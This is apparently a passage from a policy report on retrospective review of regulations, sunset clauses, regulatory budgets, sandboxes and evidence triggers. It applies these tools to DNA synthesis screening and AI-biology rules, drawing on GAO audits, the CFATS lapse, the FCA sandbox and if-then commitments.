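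Congressional auditors found in GAO's *Reexamining Regulations* (2007) that nine agencies completed more than 1,300 reviews of all kinds from 2001 to 2006. The auditors could not determine how many rules changed, because agencies often kept no record of reviews they had started themselves. Reviews required by a law or order most often led to no change. The Agricultural Marketing Service, for example, completed 11 section 610 reviews and changed nothing. The main exception was the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which worked under a separate banking law aimed at cutting burdens. Its reviews led to at least four changes to its own rules and to more than 180 proposals to Congress, made with other banking regulators.

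Officials said that voluntary reviews led to changes more often. This is unsurprising, since an agency usually starts one after a complaint or a change in technology.

Some of the required reviews were too thin to reveal much. One agency concluded that a rule needed no changes because nobody had commented on it, yet people outside government told GAO that they rarely knew reviews were happening. A more careful review by OSHA found a real fault in its 1988 standard for factory presses that start automatically once sensors show that the danger zone is clear. No company had ever used the system, because the standard required approval by an outside body that did not exist.

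President Obama's Executive Order 13563 of January 2011 made retrospective reviews more systematic by requiring agencies to publish plans and, later, to report twice a year. GAO's *Reexamining Regulations* (2014) covers the results at 22 agencies. The table shows these results alongside the earlier figures and Aldy's sample from eight departments' lists of planned reviews.

| Reviews | Number | Rules changed | Repealed or made stricter |
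|---|---|---|---|
| Nine agencies, all kinds, 2001–2006 | More than 1,300 completed | No full count | No full count |
| Agricultural Marketing Service, section 610, 2001–2006 | 11 completed | 0 | 0 |
| 22 agencies under the 2011 order, to August 2013 | 246 completed of 665 planned | 225 reviews amended the code | Not counted separately |
| Aldy's sample, to September 2014 | 37 planned | 25 final rules | Not counted separately |

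More than 90% of the 246 reviews completed under the 2011 programme led to amendments, but only 99 of the 246 were meant to reduce burdens. Other reviews clarified wording, carried out new laws or tried to make rules work better, which can mean tightening them. The Energy Department, for example, counted an update of efficiency standards for new federal buildings as a review. Agencies quantified the savings for only 38 reviews, and GAO did not check whether the promised results were achieved.

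The number of repeals is also a poor measure of how far rules have been relaxed, because deleting a rule that nobody follows tidies the code without giving anyone more freedom. The Federal Communications Commission, which took part voluntarily, eliminated about 190 obsolete regulations through its reviews, but only one of its 32 reviews focused on reducing burdens.

Agencies also listed work already under way. Only 14 of the 25 final rules in Aldy's sample mentioned the lookback. The previous administration's figures had a similar problem. The Mercatus Center's *Perspectives on Retrospective Review and Analysis* examines a list of 76 priority reforms, of which the White House declared 69 complete by January 2009. The list included 16 reports, at least two of which had concluded that no change was needed.

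Aldy also looked at the most expensive rules, generally those with an annual economic effect of at least $100 million. Of 134 such rules in the government's 2013 and 2014 reports, only eight came from a lookback, partly because Obama's programme was new and large rules take years to write. None of the 134 included a plan for a future review, and the programme's newness does not explain that omission.

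### Making rules expire unless someone reviews them

On January 19, 2021, the last full day of President Trump's first term, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule meant to force reviews of its regulations. Most of them would expire unless HHS assessed them every ten years. For regulations that were already old, the first deadline was about five years away.

According to *HHS Draws Curtain on the Healthcare Regulatory SUNSET Final Rule* (2022), a note by the law firm McGuireWoods, the SUNSET rule would have affected more than 17,000 regulations. Reviewing them all in five years would have meant about 3,400 a year. The nine agencies that GAO studied in 2007 together completed about 220 reviews a year. The comparison is rough because one review can cover several regulations, but HHS would have had great difficulty keeping up.

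Santa Clara County in California and other plaintiffs sued in March 2021. HHS, by then under President Biden, postponed the rule while the case was pending and later withdrew it, so it never took effect. In *Withdrawing Rule on Securing Updated and Necessary Statutory Evaluations Timely* (2022), the department concluded that the expiry provision was unlawful because it scheduled thousands of regulations to end regardless of how important each one was or who relied on it. The department had adopted the rule 11 weeks after proposing it, but took nearly seven months to complete the formal withdrawal, which had to follow the same procedure that protects other existing rules.

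Trump returned to the idea in April 2025, ordering several energy and environmental agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to amend certain regulations so that each would expire after a year unless officials extended it. Each extension could last up to five years. The order calls for public comment on a regulation's costs and benefits before it expires, which partly addresses HHS's objection. But an agency that let an important safety rule lapse would probably still have to defend that choice in court.

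Australia has a more established system of automatic expiry. Under its Legislation Act 2003, most federal regulations and similar instruments end about ten years after registration unless the government replaces them. The Attorney-General can postpone the date by up to two years, or align the dates of related instruments so that officials can review them together. Agencies have longer to prepare than HHS would have had, and the expiry dates come from parliament rather than from an agency rewriting its own rules in bulk.

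An Australian department has to act to keep a rule in force after its instrument expires, but it can do so by issuing a new instrument with nearly the same content. A count of expired instruments therefore overstates how much the law has loosened unless it excludes those that the government remade or that had already served their purpose.

### Regulatory budgets

A regulatory budget limits the costs that an agency may add, so it must remove old rules before issuing new ones. Trump's order of January 2017 told agencies to identify two regulations for repeal for every new one. The White House later claimed in *The Economic Benefits of Current Deregulatory Efforts* that agencies had eliminated 5.5 rules for each significant new one. The campaign group Public Citizen and others challenged the order, but a federal judge ruled in 2019 that they had not shown the injury needed to sue. Biden revoked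 the order in January 2021 before any court had settled whether it was lawful.

The 2025 version, Executive Order 14192, requires ten removals for each new rule. *Regulatory Reform Results for Fiscal Year 2025*, from OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, reports 646 deregulatory actions and only five regulatory ones, a ratio of 129 to 1. Only 218 of the 646 changed the federal code, and the rest included changes to guidance and policies. The ratio also compares unlike things, because under OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192*, a new rule counts only if it is significant, imposes costs and has no exemption.

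OIRA puts the savings at $211.8 billion. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, counted $129.7 billion for calendar year 2025 in *2025* (2026), most of it from two actions. In its newsletter, *The Daily Dish*, the Forum suggested that different periods and exempt agencies probably explain the gap. But it found the 129-to-1 claim hard to check because the government had counted items that it never published in the Federal Register.

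The totals for the following year are larger. The Straits Times' *Trump ramps up war on regulations with 702 cuts in pipeline* (2026) reports that by early July 2026 agencies had completed 752 more deregulatory actions and planned another 702. The White House projected savings of $1.5 trillion by the end of September. About $1.3 trillion of this came from repealing the 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, on which federal climate rules depended. WMAL's *EPA Says It Saved $1.6 Trillion in Deregulation* (2026) reports that in late October EPA alone claimed more than $1.6 trillion in savings. Critics object that these figures omit much of the rules' benefit.

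This is much more deregulation than earlier lookbacks produced. It is poor evidence that reviews work, because the president set the quota and most of the claimed savings came from reversing one climate policy. Congress also overturned 22 rules from late in Biden's term, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump 2.0*, but those rules were too new for anyone to have learned much from how they worked.

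A budget that counts only costs can also lead agencies to repeal the wrong rules. Aldy compares a rule that costs $100 million and brings $10 billion in benefits with one that costs $10 million and brings $1 million. Only the second deserves repeal, but repealing the first would free ten times as much room in the budget. This error is especially likely with biosecurity rules, because their costs appear every year and the attacks they prevent are hard to count.

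### Why reviews change so little

An agency that reviews its own rule has a conflict of interest. Its officials may have built careers on the rule, and Aldy notes that some fear a revision would look like an admission of error. Still, OSHA exposed a serious fault in its own standard, so Mercatus Center's *How Well Do Federal Regulations Actually Work?* goes too far in calling impartial review by the same agency nearly impossible. Aldy recommends giving reviews to officials who neither wrote nor enforce the rule, which would remove the most obvious conflict and cost less than creating a new agency.

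Missing data may matter more. In *Regulatory Policy*, Randall Lutter finds that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration regularly analyses how its rules have worked, while the EPA rarely does. The highway agency can draw on crash data it already collects. Outsiders cannot easily do this analysis instead. American Action Forum's *Lack of Information Hinders Regulatory Review* describes how undisclosed assumptions and missing data hampered an attempt to test decade-old rules against their forecasts.

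Companies that have already paid to comply may not press for repeal either, as MMJ's objections to easier terms for cannabis dispensaries illustrate. This reluctance should be strongest where compliance is mostly a one-off expense, such as buying equipment. Established companies have more reason to want relief from costs that recur every year, such as paperwork.

The lack of repeals may also mean that most of the rules were sound. Agencies analyse expensive rules before adopting them and often amend them afterwards without waiting for a formal review. *Dynamic Rulemaking* criticises review requirements for assuming that agencies do not already do this. For example, the Agricultural Marketing Service conducted 11 reviews that changed nothing, and in nine of them it explained that it had already modified the rules "numerous times" to keep up with the industry.

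This explanation is convincing where an agency can point to earlier amendments or to data on results. It does not cover rules that an agency kept because nobody commented, or rules whose effects nobody measured. Few rules come with a plan for measuring their effects, so the low number of repeals does not show how many rules are sound.

### What to measure from the first day

*Retrospective Review of Agency Rules*, a recommendation the Administrative Conference (ACUS) issued in 2014 after Aldy's study, urges agencies to design new rules so that they are easier to review later. In *Evaluating Retrospective Review of Regulations in 2014*, the GW Regulatory Studies Center adds that agencies should plan their data collection in advance and explain how a rule is meant to produce its results. The DNA screening policy of November 2026 is a useful case for this advice because its requirements take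 effect in stages and some measurements can still be made before they do.

Many suppliers already screened orders voluntarily before the policy, so a reviewer would need to know how much screening suppliers did then to avoid crediting the policy with it. Officials should also write down whom they expect the policy to stop and how. A policy meant to stop a novice from ordering a complete virus needs different evidence from one meant to stop an expert who splits the order among several suppliers.

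Since years without an attack reveal so little about whether screening works, the reviewer would need to test it directly. Officials could regularly send suppliers disguised orders for sequences of concern. If suppliers caught 95 of 100 one year and 70 the next, the method would need tightening even though nobody had been harmed. Suppliers should also record how many genuine orders they flag and how many of those prove harmless on investigation.

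These figures would show how well the policy works, but not whether the danger is large enough to justify it. To judge the danger, officials would need laboratory evidence on whether the listed sequences are harmful, and repeated trials of what people of different skill levels can do with the DNA and current AI models.

Officials should give the policy's burden on research the same attention. Approval rates leave out people who never applied, so officials should survey scientists about projects they dropped, as well as record delays and staff hours. They should report the results by laboratory size, because an average can hide a heavy burden on small laboratories. Privately funded laboratories, which the policy does not cover, could provide a comparison, though an imperfect one if suppliers screen every customer the same way.

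Some of the data would have to stay secret, because a list of the disguised orders that got through would help an attacker. The reviewer would therefore need to see the full results and to have had no part in writing the policy.

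## Sunset clauses, temporary laws and regulatory sandboxes

A rule with a sunset clause ends on a set date unless someone renews it, whereas a rule under retrospective review stays in force unless an official decides to change it. Renewing an act of Congress takes the same steps as passing a new law.

In the earlier model of an official weighing a security rule, this reversal can remove the ratchet. Without an end date, the official adopts the rule when the yearly probability of an attack is above 0.07% but repeals it only below 0.03%. If the rule expires every year, keeping it takes as much work as adopting it, so the official renews it only above 0.07%. A rule adopted during a scare therefore lapses if the probability settles at 0.04%.

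The official is still too cautious, though, because renewal has the same low threshold as adoption. A sunset clause can also end a rule that is worth keeping. If political opposition raised the official's cost of acting from $2 million to the equivalent of $60 million, the official would let the rule lapse at any probability below 0.65%, even though society benefits from the rule whenever the probability is above 0.5%.

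### The case for laws that expire

In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) argues that lawmakers should generally prefer temporary laws for newly recognised risks. One reason is that the first decision is often wrong, and lawmakers who have to decide again after three years know at least as much as before, and usually more. Where the first decision was probably right, an end date only adds work and gives opponents an easy chance to end a good law.

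Gersen's second reason for temporary laws is that people tend to overestimate dangers that are recent, vivid or catastrophic, and politicians under pressure will often act regardless of the evidence. A temporary law lets them respond without committing the country for decades, and gives the public's fear time to fade before the next vote. He accepts that the public isn't always overreacting, since people may also have underestimated a danger before it first caused harm.

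The third reason is that lobbyists often know more than legislators about their own industry, and a temporary law gives them less reason to mislead Congress. Legislators can punish a company that misled them when the law comes up for renewal a few years later. Venture capitalists release money to start-ups in stages partly for the same reason. The argument applies well to AI, where developers know far more about their models than any legislator does.

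The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás supports experimental rules as well as temporary ones. She argues (2015) that regulators who cannot make informed predictions about a new product should pay attention to timing. They can write temporary rules and test them, or use a "sunrise clause", which delays the start of a rule so that developers can prepare. An experimental rule can also apply to some people and not others, so that officials can compare the two groups. *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* (2021) recommends borrowing methods from field experiments in social science to make such trials more objective. For example, officials could pick half of all DNA suppliers at random to use a new customer check, then compare how many disguised test orders each half caught.

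### Routine renewal, bargaining and uncertainty

The idea that a deadline forces lawmakers to think again is as old as the US Constitution, which limits army funding to two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton argued that Congress would therefore have to reconsider, at least every two years, whether to keep an army at all. Congress still votes on the money, but hardly anyone treats the vote as a decision about whether to have an army.

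A recent renewal went much the same way. The Environmental Protection Agency's power to charge fees under the main American law on toxic chemicals was about to expire in 2026. Both houses of Congress held hearings on changing the law, but National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) reports that Congress put off the changes as elections approached. Congress extended the fee power to December 11 in a short-term spending act.

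Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, denies that sunset clauses tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. The model in *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* implies that renewal depends on whether key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would otherwise apply, not on the temporary policy itself. If so, a temporary rule could lapse or survive regardless of how well it worked. Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *Sunset clauses and post-legislative scrutiny*, which looks at COVID-19 laws, treats proper reviews as central to whether an end date is useful. Congress made the emergency control of fentanyl-related substances permanent without waiting for such a review.

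Deadlines also encourage bargaining. Thomas Jefferson proposed that every law and constitution should expire after 19 years. James Madison replied, as Gersen recounts, that each transition would bring lobbying and instability. A legislator whose vote is essential can ask for something unrelated in return, and can ask for more as the deadline approaches.

Temporary rules can also discourage people from spending money to comply. A university will hesitate to build a containment laboratory to satisfy a rule that might end in two years. The law professors Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams list duplicated switching costs among the drawbacks of temporary law, since people may pay once to adapt to a rule and again when it ends. But Ranchordás (2015), in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations*, suggests that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary to keep laws in step with society, which provides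 more certainty in the long run. This argument is persuasive for a reporting duty, which a company can start and stop cheaply, but much less so for a rule that requires a new building.

### What the state sunset laws achieved

American states tried automatic expiry on a large scale in the 1970s. The campaign group Common Cause promoted the idea as a way to get rid of agencies and regulations that no longer served a purpose. The first such state law passed in 1976, and half the states eventually adopted some version. Typically, an agency would close on a set date unless the legislature reviewed it and voted to continue it.

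According to Gersen, the laws soon fell out of favour. Agencies had to prepare for the reviews and legislative committees had to carry them out, while the benefits seemed few or uncertain. He quotes the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who wrote in 1982 that the laws had abolished only trivial regulations that would probably have been abolished anyway. A study of Tennessee found that legislators reviewed agencies more than before, which was an improvement, though campaigners had promised repeal. Congress debated a general sunset law but never passed one.

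### Three federal laws that reached their end dates

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress gave investigators new surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act and set 16 of them to expire at the end of 2005. After an intense debate and a short extension, Congress made 14 of the 16 permanent in March 2006 and gave the other two new end dates. Those two allowed wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone and secret court orders for business records. A third power, to monitor a foreign "lone wolf" with no known link to a terrorist group, came from a 2004 law and also had an end date.

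The business-records power is the best evidence here for sunset clauses. In 2013 the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. A federal privacy board reported in January 2014 that it had found no terrorism case involving a threat to the United States in which the bulk collection had made a concrete difference. The power expired on June 1, 2015, and Congress restored it the next day in a form that ended bulk collection. The deadline made Congress decide while the evidence was recent, although it did not produce that evidence.

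All three powers lapsed in March 2020 because the House and the Senate could not agree on another extension. Neither house had found that the terrorist threat was lower. Investigators could still use the powers in cases that had begun before the lapse.

The federal ban on certain semi-automatic "assault weapons" and large magazines also ended without such a finding. Congress passed it in 1994 for ten years, and it lapsed in September 2004 despite proposals to make it permanent. The criminologist Christopher Koper, who evaluated the ban for the Justice Department, concluded that year that renewing it would probably have a small effect on gun violence at best. But the ban had exempted weapons and magazines that people already owned, so he also thought that ten years was too soon to judge its full effect.

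The third law, on the security of chemical plants, is the closest of the three to biosecurity. From 2007, companies that held more than set amounts of dangerous chemicals had to report them to the Department of Homeland Security. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later ran the programme. It screened more than 40,000 sites and classed 3,200 as high-risk, according to Murray's *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* (2023). High-risk sites had to meet 18 standards on matters such as fences, staff vetting and incident reports, but could choose how to meet them.

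In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme for two years. Two days before the deadline, an objection in the Senate blocked the bill, and the programme lapsed on July 28. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) reports that Senator Rand Paul opposed the bill on the grounds that the programme burdened businesses, kept newcomers out of the industry and duplicated the work of other agencies. Government auditors had found some support for the last point in 2021, when they reported that six of eight other chemical-security programmes had requirements that partly overlapped with it. They also found gaps, since the law exempted some facilities. Paul's objections concerned the burden of the programme and whether it was needed alongside the others, so they were not evidence that the threat of chemical terrorism had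 fallen.

### What followed the chemical-security lapse

The programme had still not returned by November 2026, largely because of that one objection, according to CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection*. The compliance company 3E reports that industry associations and law enforcement agencies wanted it back, and that a House member tried to revive it through a defence bill. Companies had a practical reason to want it, because only the government can check a worker's name against the terrorist watchlist.

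Murray, who ran chemical security at CISA, estimated that after four months about 36,000 workers had gone unchecked and hundreds of security gaps had probably gone unnoticed. Inspectors had been visiting 160 sites a month and finding gaps at more than a third of them. She also wrote that the agency would likely have identified a known or suspected terrorist in that time. That claim, which she made while arguing for renewal, looks too strong. Since it began in December 2015, the vetting had turned up "more than 10" people with possible ties to terrorism, or roughly one every nine months. At that rate, four months without vetting would more likely than not have missed nobody, although the rate may have risen as the vetting expanded.

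Government auditors have since found lasting effects. In GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, CISA officials and companies describe the loss of vetting as the most significant challenge since the programme ended. CISA's chemical-sector staff fell from 214 to 52 between fiscal years 2024 and 2025. The agency cut back site visits, and companies told GAO that they had less contact with it after experienced staff left. In its 2026 budget proposal, the administration cited the lapse as a reason to cut inspectors and close ChemLock, the voluntary programme meant to fill some of the gap (quoted in Chemical Facility Security News, 2026). GAO recommended that CISA find a way to offer vetting to companies that want it. In May 2026, CISA was still exploring whether it had the authority to do so.

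None of these accounts describes an attack that the lapse made possible, but three years is too short a period to conclude much from that. With the invented numbers used earlier for a security rule, three years without the rule and without an attack would only lower the chance that the threat is real from 50% to 42%.

The lost staff matter more for the design of sunset clauses. Congress could pass a new chemical-security law in a week and still need years to rebuild the inspectorate, which weakens the usual defence of an end date, that lawmakers can always bring a rule back. Murray adds that companies had relied on the programme's continuity to plan their security budgets years ahead. Reducing a rule at the deadline instead of ending it avoids some of these problems. Commerce's temporary export controls on emerging technologies already work this way. A pathogen rule could fall back to registration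 and reporting, so that the agency kept its staff and records.

### How a regulatory sandbox works

Unlike a sunset clause, which changes a rule for everyone at once, a regulatory sandbox changes it for only a few participants. *Experimental lawmaking in the EU* (Ranchordás, 2021) defines sandboxes as regimes that waive or modify rules, or provide tailored guidance, for a limited time and a limited number of participants. Britain's financial services regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), opened the best-known one in 2016.

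Suppose a start-up in the UK wants to test a new way of sending money abroad. It applies to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and has to show that the product is new, could benefit customers and is ready to test. If the FCA accepts it, the two sides agree on what the start-up may do and which results it will measure and report. The FCA can grant a restricted licence, waive some of its own rules or promise not to take enforcement action over the test, but it cannot waive an act of Parliament. A case officer supervises the trial, which might last six months, involve a few hundred customers and include a plan to compensate anyone who loses money. At the end, the start-up applies for a full licence, changes the product or stops.

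A sandbox exemption ends with the trial, so nobody has to repeal it. Changing the rule for other companies takes a separate decision, which the regulator does not have to make even if the trial succeeds.

### The evidence from British finance

The FCA's own review in 2017 covered the first two groups of applicants. The FCA accepted 50 of the 146 applicants, and 41 went on to test. About 90% of the companies in the first group were continuing towards a wider launch. These figures show that the process works administratively, but the FCA had picked promising companies, and the review had no comparison group to show how they would have done without the sandbox.

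Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, led by Giulio Cornelli, produced better evidence. The FCA admits companies in groups at different dates, so the economists could compare companies already in the sandbox with similar ones that had not entered. Companies raised about 15% more capital after they entered, and their chance of raising any capital increased by half. The researchers thought the sandbox reassured investors about the companies and reduced doubts about regulation.

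The comparison removes only some of the bias, because the FCA may have admitted companies just as they were about to grow. The result also measures money raised, which is what a start-up wants from a sandbox, but not whether customers were better protected or whether the FCA wrote better rules afterwards. A company whose payments app fails can refund its customers, so the British financial sandbox offers little guidance on trials that could cause harm nobody can compensate.

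### Sandboxes for AI

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required each member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by August 2, 2026. These sandboxes mostly offer supervised guidance, not exemptions. A company agrees on a testing plan with the national authority and gets a report at the end, which it can use as evidence that its system complies with the Act. If the company follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority cannot fine it for breaches, but the company remains liable for harm to other people. The authority must be able to suspend a test if it finds a serious risk that cannot be reduced.

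Some American states go further and relax their own laws. Utah's 2024 law lets a state office sign agreements that reduce a company's legal exposure while it tests an AI product. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 lets approved companies test for up to 36 months without some state licences. Neither state can waive federal law, including the select agent rules. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers of federal rules, renewable for up to ten years in total. That is long enough for a company to build its business on a waiver, which would give it a strong reason to oppose ending it.

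### The biotechnology sandbox in S. 3741

U.S. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) in January 2026. Most of the bill deals with DNA synthesis screening, but section 5 would give NIST a year to set up a "biotechnology governance sandbox".

Under the bill, NIST would provide secure testing for biosecurity tools, bring in outside experts to develop and test "appropriate levels and methods of governance", and do research on measurement. A company could use the sandbox to test whether its software catches an order split among several suppliers. The bill does not give NIST or anyone else the power to waive a rule, so a laboratory that wanted to work with a select agent in the sandbox would still have to register. If a trial needed an exemption, an agency with authority over the rule would have to grant it under existing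 law.

The sandbox's findings might have little influence. NIST would report any promising methods to the Secretary of Commerce each year, and the White House science office, OSTP, would have to consider using them in its plan to reform biosecurity oversight. But OSTP would have to finish the plan within 90 days of the bill becoming law and start carrying it out within another 90, while the sandbox might take a year to open. Its first results would reach OSTP after the main decisions had been made. No one would be required to loosen or tighten a rule in response to the findings.

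The screening part of the bill requires a fast procedure for provisionally adding dangerous sequences to the screening list, but no equally fast procedure for removing harmless ones. It also sets no date by which a provisional entry must become permanent or end. A small sunset clause could correct this imbalance. If each provisional entry lapsed after a year unless NIST confirmed it, officials could still act quickly on a new threat, and unconfirmed entries would not build up on the list. An entry that lapsed by mistake would do limited harm, because officials could restore it through the same fast procedure.

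By June 2026 the bill had not moved beyond the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the legislation-tracking site wtfvote.us (*Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, 2026). In November NTI was still asking Congress to merge it with a House bill. If Congress does not pass it by early January 2027, when the current session ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. DNA manufacturers such as Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies support the bill. So do Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026), who say in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* that the United States lacks clear and accountable oversight of biological risks.

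### Which biological risks suit a sandbox

Even Ranchordás, who favours experiments when regulators are unsure which rules are best, does not recommend them when regulators are unsure about risks to public health or safety (*The Innovation State*, Balkinization, 2015). Applied strictly, this limit would rule out nearly every biological trial. Regulators would do better to consider what would happen if a particular trial failed.

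| Possible trial | How it could fail | Can officials undo the harm? | Suitable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quicker identity checks for universities buying DNA, with sequence screening unchanged | Suppliers miss disguised test orders | Yes, by restoring the full check | Yes |
| Lighter review of work on microbes that do not cause disease in healthy adults | A committee overlooks a minor hazard | Usually | Yes |
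| Fewer AI refusals for vetted biologists | A participant leaks or misuses an answer | They can end the access but not recall the answer | Only for less dangerous topics |
| Lower containment for a virus that spreads between people | An infected worker starts an outbreak | No | No |
| Public release of an AI model trained on dangerous viruses | Copies spread beyond anyone's control | No | No |

Officials would also learn very little from trials of the last two kinds. If each laboratory has a yearly probability *p* of causing an outbreak, the chance that *n* laboratory-years pass without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a rough upper limit for *p* of 3/*n*. If twenty laboratories worked for two years without an outbreak, officials could conclude only that the yearly risk is probably below 3/40, or 7.5%, per laboratory. To show that the risk is below one in 10,000, they would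 need about 30,000 laboratory-years without an outbreak, and a single outbreak in that time could kill more people than removing the rule would help.

Officials could test screening software by sending suppliers 1,000 disguised orders for harmless sequences that the software should flag. Within a month, they could learn the miss rate to within a few percentage points, and a supplier that missed an order would have shipped nothing dangerous.

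A sandbox can also test a stricter rule before it applies to everyone. This suits a wider range of biological risks because participants add precautions instead of dropping them. For example, a few suppliers could screen orders by what a sequence does as well as by its resemblance to known pathogens, while the rest followed the existing rules. If the new method flagged one legitimate order in five, officials would know to improve it before requiring it nationwide.

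## Scheduled reassessment and evidence triggers for AI-biology rules

A sandbox trial may show that a rule is too strict, but officials usually remain free to ignore the result. An evidence trigger removes some of that freedom, because the rule-maker names a finding in advance and commits to loosening or tightening the rule if that finding appears. Scheduled reassessment only requires officials to review the rule at fixed intervals, and the rule stays in force unless they change it. The details to check in either design are who must act, on what finding, by when, and what happens if nobody does.

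### If-then commitments

The best-known evidence triggers for AI are if-then commitments. Karnofsky (2024), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gives their general form: if an AI model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay releasing the model if necessary. He helped METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, develop the idea in 2023.

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) gives an example involving weapons of mass destruction. A model crosses the "tripwire" if its advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance, for instance above 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The example assumes this person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. Once a model crosses the tripwire, the developer may offer it only where a determined user would reliably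 fail to get such advice, and must store its weights where terrorists are very unlikely to steal them. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not release the model or even keep it.

Since most tests are easier than making a real weapon, Karnofsky suggests a buffer, with safeguards starting when tests show a model getting close to the tripwire. The consequences for a developer that ignores the result depend on who enforces the commitment. He expected voluntary promises to fail under commercial pressure in the long run, and Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause suggests he was right.

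The example has no step for lifting the safeguards, even when a laboratory trial later shows that the test scores that triggered them overstated the danger. In principle, a new model that tested as safe would be exempt, but this will rarely happen because new models are usually more capable than old ones. The buffer makes the omission more serious because it brings in safeguards before anyone has shown that the capability exists.

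The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) also recommends an "if-then" strategy, but for monitoring. It assigns this monitoring to the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Biological AI models need large amounts of good data, so the agencies can get early warning of what models may soon do by watching for new data. If researchers clearly link viral sequences to the severity of disease, for example, the agencies should test whether AI models can predict or design virulence. If someone builds a model that can predictably generate a new virus able to copy itself, the agencies should assess the risk of bioweapons.

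The recommendation sets no penalty for inaction and no deadline for an assessment once a condition is met. Researchers arguably met the last of these conditions in September 2025, when they used Evo models to design working viruses that infect bacteria. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a blog post from the University of Virginia, praises the strategy as an alternative to blanket restrictions, which is fair because the strategy would delay new restrictions until there was some sign of danger. But the strategy does not specify when officials should remove existing restrictions.

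### Planned adaptation

Environmental and safety regulators have more experience with rules that change as knowledge improves. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, examined 32 American initiatives for updating rules. Only five had both committed in advance to re-examining a rule from scratch and made an organised effort to gather new facts for that purpose. Six of the others were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that anyone had kept them. The highway safety agency studied the effects of its rules, but its staff knew of no case where it had used the studies to adjust a rule.

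The most developed of the five programmes covers air pollution. Congress requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its health standards for six common pollutants every five years. EPA's research staff summarise the science, and a committee of outside specialists checks the summary before policy officials consider whether to change the standard. EPA has often missed the five-year deadline, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to. But the reviews have led it to tighten some standards and relax others, whereas few of the biological rules examined so far have led to changes in both directions.

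Congress also funded a ten-year research programme on particulate matter (soot and other fine particles) to inform the coming reviews. Early standards had covered all particles suspended in the air. Studies then linked the smaller ones most strongly to illness, so EPA switched to particles under 10 micrometres across and later added a limit for those under 2.5. A rule for biological AI models based on the number of computing operations may need a similar correction once researchers find a measure that tracks the danger more closely.

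In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence work separately from those who change the rule. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes but cannot rewrite aviation rules, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets. Congress made the board fully independent in a 1975 law, after cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10s and critics accused the FAA of resisting the board's advice. The authorities have since carried out more than 80% of the board's recommendations. The board needs no fixed schedule because each accident starts an investigation.

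McCray and colleagues point out that a planned review can also encourage research. Nobody has much reason to pay for research on a question that the government treats as closed, but when a review is scheduled, scientists and funders know when their results could matter. A scheduled review might have encouraged research on Schedule I drugs.

Agencies rarely adopt such programmes by choice. Some officials told the researchers that they had too little money to re-examine old rules. The researchers suggest that changing a rule can make an agency look inconsistent. Punishing a company for breaking a rule that may soon disappear is also awkward. Biologists have at least discussed the approach. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) reports on a 2016 conference that included a session on synthetic biology.

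### Provisional measures in trade law

The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health generally requires countries to support import restrictions with science, but Article 5.7 lets a country restrict imports provisionally when the scientific evidence is insufficient (quoted in full in Lang, 2008, *SPS Provisional Measures*). The country must then look for the missing information and review the restriction "within a reasonable period of time". Prevost (2005) explains that negotiators included the article because governments generally regard such temporary action as legitimate.

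Japan imposed strict conditions on American apples to keep out fire blight, a bacterial disease of fruit trees, and argued that Article 5.7 allowed this. The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, rejected that argument in *Japan* (2003). It held that evidence is insufficient only if there is too little of it, or its quality is too poor, to assess the risk adequately. Scientists had studied fire blight at length, and their work pointed to a negligible risk from the apples, so Japan could not treat the evidence as insufficient just because some uncertainty remained.

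Under this reading, a provisional restriction loses its exemption as soon as research makes a proper risk assessment possible. The government must then justify the restriction with that assessment or withdraw it. If it does neither, the restriction stays until another country brings a case and wins. Japan eased its rules on apples only in 2005, after a second ruling against it.

The same test would be less effective for AI and biology, because evidence about deliberate misuse is so thin that a government could call its rules provisional for many years. The duty to seek the missing information would matter more. Enforcing Article 5.7 also depends on exporting countries having enough money at stake to sue. A graduate student whose questions a chatbot refuses is in a much weaker position, though NIH's 1978 procedure for recombinant DNA gave individual scientists a way to demand an answer.

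| Design | Who must act | On what finding | By when | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's if-then commitment | The AI developer | A model reaches or nears the tripwire | Before release | Nothing, unless a regulator enforces it |
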